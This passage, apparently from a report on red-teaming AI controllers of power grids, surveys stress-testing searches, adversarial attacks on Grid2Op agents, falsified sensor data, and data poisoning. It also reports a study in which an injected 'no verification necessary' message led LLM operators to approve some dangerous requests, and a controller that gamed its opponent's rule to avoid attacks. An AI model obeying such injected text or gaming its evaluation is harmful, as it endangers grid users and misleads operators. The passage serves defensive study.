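The total of −12 also assumes that the three shocks are independent. In a storm, the loss of one line makes the loss of its neighbours more likely. If the second and third shocks each have a log-likelihood of −1 once the first has happened, the total is −6, and the path is another 400 times more likely. The formula can account for this only if the team simulates the storm and makes the shock probabilities depend on it.

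Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. It does not limit the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure path has a probability of 6 in a million and 10,000 others are each a hundredth as likely, those others together are 100 times as likely as the path the search found. A team that needs the total still has to use importance sampling or splitting.

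### What the method found in aircraft software

The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system then in development for the US Federal Aviation Administration that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an ACAS X instruction.

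The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while plain random simulation found none in any of the computing times the researchers compared. The researchers started each encounter with the aircraft already likely to come close, so the 18 per cent is not an accident rate. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the software had decided which aircraft should climb and which should descend pair by pair, and all three ended up with conflicting messages and the same instruction. The developers already knew about this fault, so finding it without being told where to look was a useful check that the search could detect a real weakness.

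The researchers had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see or save. They got around this by controlling the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine which "random" events it produces. Replaying the same seeds brings the simulation back to exactly the same point, from which the search can try something new. To choose among the seeds it had already tried at a point, the search picked the one with the highest value of

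$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average score that followed that choice, $N$ the number of visits to the point, $n$ the number of times the search had made the choice, and $c$ a constant. The first term favours choices that have worked well and the second favours those with few trials. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), an adversary based on a neural network found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

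Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They rewarded the adversary for making the new system fail when the old one did not. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 paths where only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 39 where only TCAS failed. A grid operator thinking of replacing a conventional tool with a learned controller needs the same comparison, because a controller that is safer on average can still introduce failures the old tool never had.

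Later uses have mostly involved vehicles, including cars and electric ferries, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). The paper also mentions one use closer to an LLM agent in a control room, in which researchers searched for prompt changes that make a language model plan badly. Such a search needs a probability for each change of wording, which is harder to estimate than the probability of losing a power line.

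### Other searches

Other methods differ mainly in what the team has to supply and what kind of failure it gets back.

| Search | What the team supplies | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A probability for every disturbance | The likeliest failure it can reach |
| Falsification | A formal specification and limits on the disturbances | Any breach of the specification, often a severe one |
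| Bayesian optimisation | A severity score and a short list of adjustable conditions | A severe failure in few runs |
| Tree search | A simulator that can return to an earlier point | A sequence of disturbances, step by step |
| Search for variety | Features that distinguish one failure from another | A collection of different failures |

The categories overlap, as the aircraft study shows by using tree search to carry out adaptive stress testing.

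Falsification means finding any disturbance that makes the system break a stated rule. Engineers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. "The frequency must always stay above 49 hertz" becomes $\Box(f > 49)$, where the box means "always". A program can then calculate the robustness of a run, which for this rule is the lowest frequency minus 49. A run that dips to 49.3 has a robustness of 0.3, and one that dips to 48.8 has −0.2 and breaks the rule. The search looks for disturbances that lower this number. It does not require their probabilities, so it suits attacks for which no records exist, but it may return an event that would never happen.

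When a search tests several rules at once, differences in their units can distort it. A line 50 megawatts below its limit scores as much safer than a frequency 0.3 hertz above its lower limit, although the line may be closer to failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe rescaling the variables as one remedy, though it requires knowing their range in advance.

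Bayesian optimisation is useful when each simulation is slow. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far to predict how severe an untried condition would be and how uncertain that prediction is. The next run tests a condition that looks severe or is still poorly understood. This works well when only a few numbers vary, such as demand, wind output and signal delay, but badly if the adversary can choose a new disturbance at each of a hundred steps, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a related approach to estimate the probability of failure, and also finds examples of failures and the most likely one.

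Tree search saves time on long sequences because many of them share a beginning, which it can reuse. But it has to return to exactly the same point, which is a problem when an LLM agent's answers vary at random. A utility that rents the model from a developer may have no way to reproduce an earlier answer. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can cope with randomness, and it only needs to restart the simulation and step forward. Corso and colleagues warn in their survey that such training can take many runs and is sometimes brittle. Those runs also take a long time if the agent needs several seconds for each decision.

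A search for variety keeps an archive of failures instead of a single best one. The team might divide the archive by region, season and type of first disturbance, keep the most likely failure for each combination, and create new tests by altering those in the archive. With five regions, four seasons and three types of disturbance, the search could return up to 60 distinct failures.

Rewarding variety can reduce the total number of failures a search finds. In one set of tests in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a search that aimed only for failures found 196 on average, while two versions that also rewarded variety found 143 and 147. The difference was not significant in a car-control application. For a controller about to go into service, finding 143 failures with 30 causes would be more useful than finding 196 with five, so a team should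 compare searches by the number of distinct causes they find.

### Finding what the simulator leaves out

An automated search cannot find a failure caused by a disturbance that nobody put into the simulator. If the simulator includes only lost power lines and false readings, the search will never find a failure caused by a maintenance crew's paper log being a day out of date. People have to identify such causes, and engineers have developed several structured methods for doing so.

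System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for hazards in control loops. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, the team then asks what would happen if the controller didn't take it when it should, took it when it was unsafe, took it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. For example, opening a switch to relieve an overloaded line is unsafe if a parallel line is out for repair, so the team asks how the controller could come to treat the parallel line as in service. The out-of-date paper log might be one answer. The controller can make this mistake without any component breaking, so a study of component failures would probably miss it.

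A pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, needs less preparation. The team imagines that the project has already failed badly, and each person writes down why. For a trading agent, the team might imagine that it lost most of the firm's capital without exceeding any limit. Someone may recall that a data feed repeats the previous day's prices on public holidays, or that a colleague once raised a limit for a large client and forgot to lower it. People find it easier to mention such things when the exercise assumes failure than when they have to object to a plan their colleagues support.

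Idaho National Laboratory's method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, starts from the worst outcomes and works backwards. The owner first picks the few events that would threaten the organisation's ability to do its job, such as the destruction of large transformers that take years to replace. For each event, the team maps the equipment, software, suppliers and people involved, works out what an attacker would need to know and reach, and looks for an engineering change that would make the event impossible. That change may be as simple as a mechanical protection that no software can override. The team assumes that a capable attacker will get in, so it can find routes that it would dismiss if it trusted the outer defences.

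These methods depend on what the participants know, and they do not produce a probability. They help an automated search most by adding to its list of disturbances. Once the STPA team has found the out-of-date log, an engineer can add "the controller's record of line status is up to a day old" to the simulator, and the search can find which combinations of lost lines make the outdated record dangerous.

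### Language models as adversaries

Researchers have also tried using language models to propose scenarios. Most of this work does not test AI-run infrastructure. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) generates collisions for driving tests, and *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) generates economic crises to test investment portfolios. The two grid studies below are more informative because they compare language models with simpler methods.

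Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, asked language models to find the most damaging two-line outages on a simulated grid. Each model could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before naming its choices for the worst 20. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, identified 30 per cent of the worst 20 on average, compared with 8 per cent for random choice. But a simple rule that checked the pairs of lines carrying the most power before the outage identified 52 per cent, and it found the single worst pair in all eight versions of the grid.

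GPT-5.5 had that same ranking as one of its tools and could have scored 52 per cent by checking the first 80 pairs on it. Its results varied widely between versions of the grid, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Qwen3.5 relied on a different ranking and scored 8 per cent, no better than chance. Command-R found some severe outages but usually failed to submit a report. The simulation left out voltage problems and had no AI controller, so it tests whether a model can find weak points in a grid. A formula can find these more easily than it can find errors in a learned controller's behaviour.

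The results look better in *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), in which three small language models proposed routes by which an attack on a test grid's communication network could reach the power equipment. The grid had 14 buses, which are points where lines, generators and customers connect. The researchers compared the models' choices with simulations of the damage each component's failure would cause. Without extra help, the models named about a third of the three most critical routers. With threat reports based on two standard catalogues of attack methods, they named between 66 and 100 per cent.

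Some of the other scores are less impressive than they seem. The best models matched about 85 per cent of the seven most critical buses, but the grid has only 14 buses, so picking seven at random would match half on average. Up to 48 per cent of the proposed routes were identical to routes from a reference method that combined threat scores with simulated damage, but this measures agreement with the researchers' own method, not the damage the routes would do. The models took 40 to 90 seconds per route, while the reference method took nearly six minutes, about half of it for the simulation. Saving a few minutes matters little on a grid this small but could matter on a large one, which Elshazly and colleagues leave to future work.

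For markets, the argument for using language models is that they can react to the meaning of news. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) simulates a market for a digital currency meant to hold a fixed price. It argues that LLM traders would panic over an audit that reveals a shortfall but not over a minor software fix, whereas random price shocks make no such distinction. But the LLM traders took 45 to 90 seconds per round, compared with milliseconds for random shocks, so the large experiments used simpler programs that imitated the LLM traders. The researchers have not yet compared the two approaches directly.

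On this evidence, a language model is more useful for suggesting disturbances a team has not thought of than for replacing a numerical search. Any team that uses one as the adversary should also run random choice and the best simple rule for comparison, each with the same number of simulations.

### How a search can mislead

A search that rewards failure also rewards any simulator error that makes failure easier. Random testing may hit such an error occasionally, but a search that finds one will keep returning to it. This problem comes from the simulation gap, the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the real system would. Lee and colleagues found collisions in which one aircraft suddenly swerved towards another, but noted that their simulator made these too likely because it left out the early warnings that alert real pilots to nearby traffic. Some grid simulators record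 a blackout whenever their power-flow calculation fails to reach a solution, so an adversary can learn to make the calculation fail when the real grid would keep working.

To check whether a failure comes from an error in the simulator, teams usually replay it in a second, more detailed simulator, preferably one written by different people, and have an engineer trace the physical cause. It also helps to change the conditions slightly, because a blackout that disappears when demand changes by a thousandth may be a numerical artifact. If the team finds an error, it should correct the first simulator and search again, since the search may have focused on the error and missed real failures.

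Searches also return the same failure repeatedly, because once an adversary has found one reliable route to failure, small variations on it score well. The 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and the older system did not came from only 10 of the 2,700 starting situations. Teams can group failures by cause before counting them, restart the search from different conditions, and penalise disturbances that resemble earlier ones. If the developers can repair the controller, the team can also fix the first failure and rerun the search, though the repair may create new failures.

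A third problem is that the search can rely on disturbances that no one could produce. Some of the aircraft collisions required a pilot to fly hard against the instruction before obeying it. A market adversary with no spending limit might crash prices with an order larger than any bank could fund. When disturbances arise by chance, the log-likelihood term in the reward discourages implausible ones, provided the probabilities are realistic. The team can also impose rules, as some driving researchers do when they penalise simulated road users for breaking traffic laws.

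If the adversary represents a deliberate attacker, the team should replace $g(a)$ with an estimate of the effort each disturbance requires and cap the total effort. This can reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If an attacker could cause the large shock with a single stolen password but needed three separate break-ins to cause the moderate ones, the large shock would be the greater danger.

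Some realistic disturbances may be impossible for any controller to survive. The team can check this by giving the same disturbances to a planning program that knows in advance what is coming. If that program can prevent a blackout, the controller made a mistake. If no sequence of actions works, the grid itself needs strengthening. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) used a baseline planner in this way and found that 6,938 of 10,000 generated tasks in Flappy Bird, a simple video game, were impossible. The planner must be fast, however. Another planner in the same comparison ran out of time on 7,711 of the 10,000 tasks, so it was unclear whether the player or the game was at fault.

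## What happened when researchers attacked AI agents running simulated power grids?

Most experiments that attack AI grid controllers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that grew out of a series of competitions. The French grid operator RTE started the competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), to interest machine-learning researchers in grid control. RTE also developed Grid2Op because a program cannot learn by trial and error on a real grid, according to Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 20 lines and 5 generators, which *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes as "a slightly adapted version" of a standard 14-bus test grid. By 2022, the grid had 186 lines, 62 generators and more than 70,000 possible switching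 actions in its substations, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025).

### What the agent sees and does

Simulated time advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent sees which lines are in service, how the substations connect them, how much power each line carries relative to its limit, and how much each generator produces and each customer uses. It also sees when maintenance crews will take lines out of service.

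The agent can then do nothing, switch a line on or off, or rearrange a substation. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to. Moving some connections to the second busbar splits the substation into two separate points, which changes the grid's topology. The agent can also redispatch, which means shifting output from some generators to others, within limits on how fast each can change. Later competitions added batteries and the option of curtailing wind and solar power.

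*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the latest edition, the AI4REALNET challenge. A line disconnects if it stays above its limit for more than three consecutive steps, or immediately if it exceeds twice its limit. After the agent acts on a line or substation, it cannot act on the same one again for three steps.

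The run ends early if the simulator can't find a workable solution for the power flows or the generators can't make the changes needed to balance supply and demand. Researchers count either outcome as a blackout, even though a real grid might have kept working.

### A fixed opponent

For the 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the organisers added an opponent that cut power lines during each run. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes how it worked. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, during which the agent could not reconnect it. It chose the line at random but favoured those carrying more current than usual. To avoid making the task too hard, the organisers picked ten lines that agents already had to manage without during maintenance.

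The researchers tested four leading agents with and without the opponent, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing a scenario scores 80. Three of the agents came from the competition with the opponent. Of these, the one that did best under attack scored 71 without attacks and 61 with them. The fourth agent came from an earlier competition without attacks, and its score fell from 58 to 19. This suggests that training under attack helps, but one agent is too small a comparison group to prove it, as Omnes and colleagues acknowledge. The agent with the highest score without attacks, 74, dropped to 45 under attack and fell behind two agents it had beaten.

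The researchers then removed the opponent and measured how well each agent had prepared the grid for a loss. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and gave it a stability score $S$ of 1 if nothing overloaded and 0 if something did. With the lines ordered from worst to best, the agent's score was

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\lambda (j-1)/(n-1)}\, S_j$$

The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the worst fifth of the lines carried 95 per cent of the weight. With ten lines, a single dangerous one lowers the agent's score by about 78 per cent of the maximum, even if the other nine are safe.

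Only the best agent clearly beat a simple program that did nothing except reconnect lines. An agent that had scored 52 under attack was hardly better prepared than that program. The test gives agents no chance to respond after the loss, so Omnes and colleagues think this agent survived attacks mainly by repairing the damage.

This may be partly because competition agents do nothing until the load on some line passes a threshold. They have worked this way since 2019, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Such an agent will not rearrange a lightly loaded grid, even if losing one more line would overload it.

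### An adversary that learned

Omnes and colleagues did not train an opponent, because they would have needed reliable and varied agents to train it against. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, used the competition winners for this. Their adversary was a reinforcement-learning program that worked as follows:

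1. It observed the state of the grid, much as the agent did.
2. Once every 50 steps, or about four hours, it could disconnect one line from a set of about a sixth of all lines.
3. The agent responded, and the simulator calculated the new power flows.
4. The adversary received the negative of the agent's reward, so it learned to choose cuts that raised the agent's costs or ended the run.

The main tests ran scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days, on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. The KAIST and PARL agents had each won one of the two 2020 competitions. Pan and colleagues compared the learned adversary with uniformly random cuts and with random cuts that favoured heavily loaded lines, as in the competition. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout over ten scenarios.

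| Adversary | KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | KAIST agent, larger grid | PARL agent, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random cuts | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random cuts favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned cuts | 160 | 35 | 7 |

Both agents collapsed under attack, though their results are not directly comparable because they ran in different versions of the larger grid. Under learned attack, the PARL agent went from completing every scenario to lasting 35 minutes on average. That is too short for a second cut, so losing one line was usually enough to make the agent fail.

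On the larger grid, random cuts caused 97 per cent as many lost steps as the learned attack did for the KAIST agent, and 89 per cent as many for the PARL agent. The KAIST agent lasted 35 steps under learned attack and 44 under cuts that favoured loaded lines. That difference is about the size of the experimental error, although the agent's reward was clearly lower under learned attack. If a red team reported only the learned result, these agents would look vulnerable to a clever attacker, when an unlucky series of storms might do nearly as much damage.

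This fragility is hard to reconcile with the competition, where the best agents coped with one cut a day for a week. Cuts could come almost six times as often in Pan and colleagues' tests, but that can't fully explain the difference, because 104 steps leave time for only two or three cuts. The set of lines at risk or the length of the outages may also matter. The survival times therefore describe how these agents fared in one test, not their general resistance to line failures. They also do not measure the probability of a blackout, since the adversary faced no penalty for choosing unlikely failures.

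### Attacking an agent the adversary has never met

The results in the table come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the agent's internals. The term overstates the access needed here, because the adversary mainly had to practise against the agent and see how it responded. Pan and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, which don't require access to the internals, by training an adversary against one agent and then using it against another.

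An adversary trained against the KAIST agent cut the survival of the NANYANG agent, another competition entry, from 451 steps to 98. An adversary trained against NANYANG itself, the weaker of the two agents, cut it only to 186. Pan and colleagues conclude that the first adversary had learned which lines were critical to the grid, and that an operator therefore cannot protect a controller by keeping its code secret. An attacker would still need a good model of the grid, since all the agents in this comparison ran on the same one.

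Pan and colleagues also noticed that the agent that did better in calm conditions could be more fragile under attack. KAIST survived 790 steps without attacks, far more than NANYANG, but only 18 against an adversary trained on KAIST. This comparison is unfair to KAIST because the adversary was not trained on NANYANG. Against an adversary trained on a third, much weaker agent, which is a fairer test, KAIST earned a lower reward than NANYANG but survived slightly longer, 444 steps to 409. This is weak evidence on its own, but Omnes and colleagues also found that the top scorer in calm conditions lost its lead under attack. An operator choosing between controllers should not assume that their ranking in calm conditions will hold under attack.

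### Training against the adversary

The obvious defence is to let the agent practise under attack. In its ideal form, the agent's parameters $\theta$ and the adversary's parameters $\theta'$ solve

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\theta'}\; J(\theta,\theta')$$

where $J$ is the agent's expected reward. An agent that does well against the worst possible adversary will do at least as well against every other, provided they can only make the same kinds of cuts. Pan and colleagues solved a simpler problem. They gave the KAIST agent 100 rounds of ordinary training, followed by 100 rounds in which one fixed adversary attacked it. The next table gives the average steps survived, out of 864, after training against different adversaries.

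| Adversary in training | Tested without cuts | Tested with random cuts | Tested with cuts favouring loaded lines | Tested with learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

After training against the learned adversary, the agent survived 333 steps under learned attack, up from 46. The training also helped against both kinds of random cut and improved the agent's performance in calm conditions, which is unusual for a safety measure. Training against random cuts did not protect the agent from the learned adversary, which suggests that more random testing would not have fixed the weakness.

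Even so, the hardened agent's grid blacked out after about 28 hours under attack, on average. Without attacks, the agent had no blackouts in ten scenarios, but by the calculation used for the rule of three, that result is compatible with a blackout rate of up to 26 per cent. The grid was also small compared with a national one, although Pan and colleagues expected the results to carry over.

Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This is sensible for judging how a controller responds, since it had no time to respond in those cases. But a controller might have prevented some of these blackouts by preparing the grid in advance, so the exclusion also hides failures of preparation, which Omnes and colleagues had tried to measure.

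The most important limit is that the hardened agent faced the same adversary it had trained against. An attacker would look for the new agent's remaining weaknesses. Pan and colleagues left repeated training of both sides to future work, citing earlier evidence that it converges slowly and does not make agents more robust. The rise from 46 to 333 steps therefore shows that the agent learned to withstand one pattern of attack. The gain could be much smaller against an adversary retrained to beat it.

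### When both sides keep learning

Adversarial Resilience Learning is an attempt to train an attacker agent and a defender agent together. The attacker is rewarded for destabilising a system and the defender for keeping it stable. According to *The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation* (2020), neither agent has built-in knowledge of power grids or knows that the other exists. The defender has to deal with a rise in voltage whether it comes from an attack or from a street full of solar panels on a sunny afternoon.

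*Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018) gave the first demonstration, setting two very simple agents against each other on a small grid. The attacker pushed voltages more than 5 per cent above normal despite the defender. The researchers could not establish why the defender lost. The two agents appeared to be using different average voltages, possibly because the defender always moved second. If so, the order of turns may have decided the outcome. The attacker also seemed to learn faster with an opponent than alone, but the researchers could not explain that either.

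In *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge*, Veith and colleagues (2020) extended the design to include the grid's communication network and electricity market. In one scenario, five attacker agents cooperate against a single defender, which represents the grid operator. Three of the attackers control grid equipment, one has access to the communication network and one bids in the market. This setup could reveal attacks that a program limited to cutting lines could not find, such as a bid that makes a later loss of equipment more damaging.

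Joint training addresses the main gap in Pan and colleagues' defence because the attacker keeps adapting. But a defender that learns to beat the current attacker may forget how to beat an earlier one, so a team would need to keep old attackers and test against them too. The early demonstrations are too small to show whether joint training produces a safer grid controller than training against a fixed attacker.

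### False readings

An adversary does not have to touch the power lines if it can change what the agent sees. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, a study from the AI4REALNET project, tested this on a learned agent that switches the 14-bus grid. The grid itself stayed as it was, but the agent received false data about generation, demand and line flows. The researchers compared three ways of falsifying the data:

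- Random errors imitated faulty equipment. A reading dropped to zero or drifted from its true value, for half an hour on average.
- A gradient attack, which works out how small changes in the readings affect the agent's choice, altered readings by up to 10 per cent at every step to make the agent's preferred action look worse.
- A reinforcement-learning adversary chose when to interfere and how. It could replace a few readings with zero or a very large number, or alter readings by up to 10 per cent to steer the agent towards a particular action.

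Over 35 runs of up to four weeks each, the agent withstood the first two well. It usually kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time, except when a new random error could start at every step. Under the learned adversary, reward and survival time both fell below 30 per cent of normal.

The learned adversary changed about 53 of the agent's actions in every 1,000 steps. Constant random errors changed 34 and did far less harm, so the number of wrong actions is a poor guide to the damage. Part of the learned adversary's advantage must come from choosing when to attack, a weakness that red teams also study separately. The comparison with the gradient attack was uneven because only the learned adversary could insert a zero or an absurdly large number. A basic check on whether readings are plausible might stop those values, but Tjhay and colleagues ran the test without one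 and did not separate the effect of those values from that of subtler changes. They also used a much smaller grid than the ones in recent competitions.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can feed a controller false readings while it is running, or can alter the data it learns from, so that the controller is already flawed when the operator installs it. The second method is called data poisoning. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed both kinds of attack on power systems in *Data Poisoning* and found far less research on poisoning. They attribute the gap to an assumption that training takes place somewhere secure.

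Most of the poisoning studies in the review concern programs that forecast demand or detect faults, theft and false measurements. The target closest to a controller is a reinforcement-learning agent that sets energy prices. Researchers altered its training experience to reverse the direction in which it learned. Such an attack can stop the agent from improving, make it lose money or increase peak demand. Agah and colleagues found that papers on poisoning propose defences less often.

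L2RPN agents learn from simulated data, so to poison their training an attacker would need access to the developer's computers or to the data that feeds the simulator. The risk grows if an operator retrains the agent on measurements from the grid, because anyone who can falsify a sensor's readings can then corrupt the training data. Testing the finished agent may not reveal the poisoning, because the agent can behave normally until it meets the conditions the attacker chose. A red team would also have to examine where the training data came from and compare the agent with one trained on clean data.

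### What newer controllers change

More recent controllers look stronger, but the evidence is mixed. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) found in their own experiments on the 14-bus grid that learned agents still struggled when an opponent cut lines. But in the 2026 AI4REALNET challenge, the controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on a grid with 186 lines.

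Their controller contains no learned decision rule. It proposes a range of actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and compares the results by line loads and costs. It also has rules to prepare for planned outages. The researchers tried adding learned components at three points, but none detectably improved the controller. They caution that this result applies to the versions they tested, not to learned control in general.

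The controller also took advantage of a rule the opponent followed. The grid had three regions, with 22 attackable lines in total, and the opponent cancelled its attack in a region if any attackable line there was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one attackable line in each region switched off whenever the load on the grid was low enough. In 764 practice runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62, or from about three a week to about one every twelve weeks.

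At least 702 of those runs therefore contained no attack, so the controller's success rate on them mostly measures how well it ran the grid undisturbed. Without the trick, it completed 679 runs instead of 706, which suggests that it could withstand most of these attacks. But the attacks were random cuts that favoured loaded lines. A real attacker could choose another line, and the grid would already be weaker with one line switched off. Krame Kadurha and colleagues make this point and call for adversaries that adapt their timing and targets. Because a controller can exploit a flaw in its opponent, a red team should count the attacks that took place as well as the blackouts.

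### Language models as operators

Researchers testing LLM agents as grid operators have mostly checked whether they can do the job. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of LLM agents that correct overloads and voltage problems on standard test grids, trying each action in an isolated simulation first and undoing it if necessary. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) puts household LLM agents through power-outage scenarios. Outside power grids, *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests attacks on teams of LLM operators in a simulated nuclear control room and measures harm by the effect on the plant.

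A check in simulation, like the one in Grid-Agent, protects the grid only if the simulation starts from accurate data. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) had three Claude models from Anthropic decide whether solar installations on a simulated local network could export more power. In some cases, an attacker had falsified readings so that a dangerous request looked safe. A conventional safety check that relied on those readings approved nearly all of the dangerous requests.

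The LLM agents did better, because they could consult separate customer meters and usually did. Three models each handled the same 29 dangerous requests under two versions of an attack that falsified readings, and none of their 174 decisions caused a voltage violation. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the failure rate could still be up to about 10 per cent. The agents were also cautious, allowing only about 70 per cent of the extra power in cases where all of it was safe.

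The 14-bus agent that Tjhay and colleagues attacked had no way to get a second reading. An LLM agent with tools can get one, which may be its main advantage, but this helps only if the agent uses the tools. When Xia added a message claiming that no verification was necessary, two of the three models approved a few dangerous requests. Errors in the network's own records also led to violations, even without an attacker.

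Xia's proposed defence is a separate check that the agent cannot bypass, based on meters outside the attacker's control. It blocked nearly all the remaining dangerous decisions. In a further test, Xia gave two of the models the same check as a tool. The models used it almost every time, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from requests the check had wrongly approved, mostly because of errors in the network records.

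## How do red teams look for cascading failures?

The attacks on simulated grid controllers usually began with one lost line or one false reading. Whether a lost line leads to further failures depends on how much spare capacity the rest of the grid has at that moment.

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry power from cheap power stations to a city. If each line is carrying 60 megawatts and one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the grid holds. If two fail, the last would have to carry 180, so it fails as well. If each line is carrying 70 megawatts, a single failure leaves 105 on each of the other two. Unless someone reduces the flow within minutes, a relay disconnects one of them, the last line fails because it would have to carry 210, and the city loses power.

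Above a total of 200 megawatts, or about 67 per line, losing one of the three lines overloads the other two, which can carry only 200 between them. Nothing in normal operation shows that the total has passed this threshold. At 70 megawatts each, every line is still 30 per cent below its limit, so a controller that checks only for overloads would allow the load.

The controller may have a strong incentive to raise the flow further. If the cheap stations save 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, raising the flow from 180 to 210 megawatts saves about 5.3 million dollars a year. If each line fails once in ten years, a 30-day trial has a 98 per cent chance of showing these savings and no failure, so the controller's record would probably look better even though it had used up the safety margin.

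Adding the N-1 criterion as a hard constraint helps, but a good optimiser will then run the lines at exactly 200 whenever that is cheapest. Human operators who kept the flow at 180 had some room for mistakes, whereas at 200 a metering error of 1 per cent is enough for the next line failure to start a cascade. A red team should therefore record whether the grid blacks out and how close the controller brings it to the tipping point at each step.

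### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In the largest recent cascade in Europe, which affected Spain and Portugal, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised it further. This differs from a cascade in which lines overload one after another.

As alternating current builds up and releases the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines, power moves back and forth. This reactive power does no lasting work, but it largely determines voltage, which rises with a local surplus and falls with a shortage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while heavily loaded lines absorb it. Generators can also absorb it, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

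The times below come mainly from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full 472-page report.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate about 0.63 times a second, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
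| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation, about 0.2 times a second, runs across the continental grid |
| 12:32:00 | The oscillations have died down, but voltage in Spain starts to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a further 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, a further 928 megawatts |
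| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Iberian system collapses |

More than 50 million people lost power. Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning.

The operators' remedies contributed to the collapse. To damp the oscillations, they reduced exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain. This worked, but it spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. These had to be reconnected manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

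Voltage control mattered so much because most of the equipment that should have stopped the rise responded weakly or made it worse. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Several large conventional generators also absorbed less than the rules required. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the level above which some generators no longer had to stay connected. Others disconnected before the voltage reached that level because their protection settings did not comply with the rules. The panel found no single root cause, but its simulations showed that more reactive-power capacity in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

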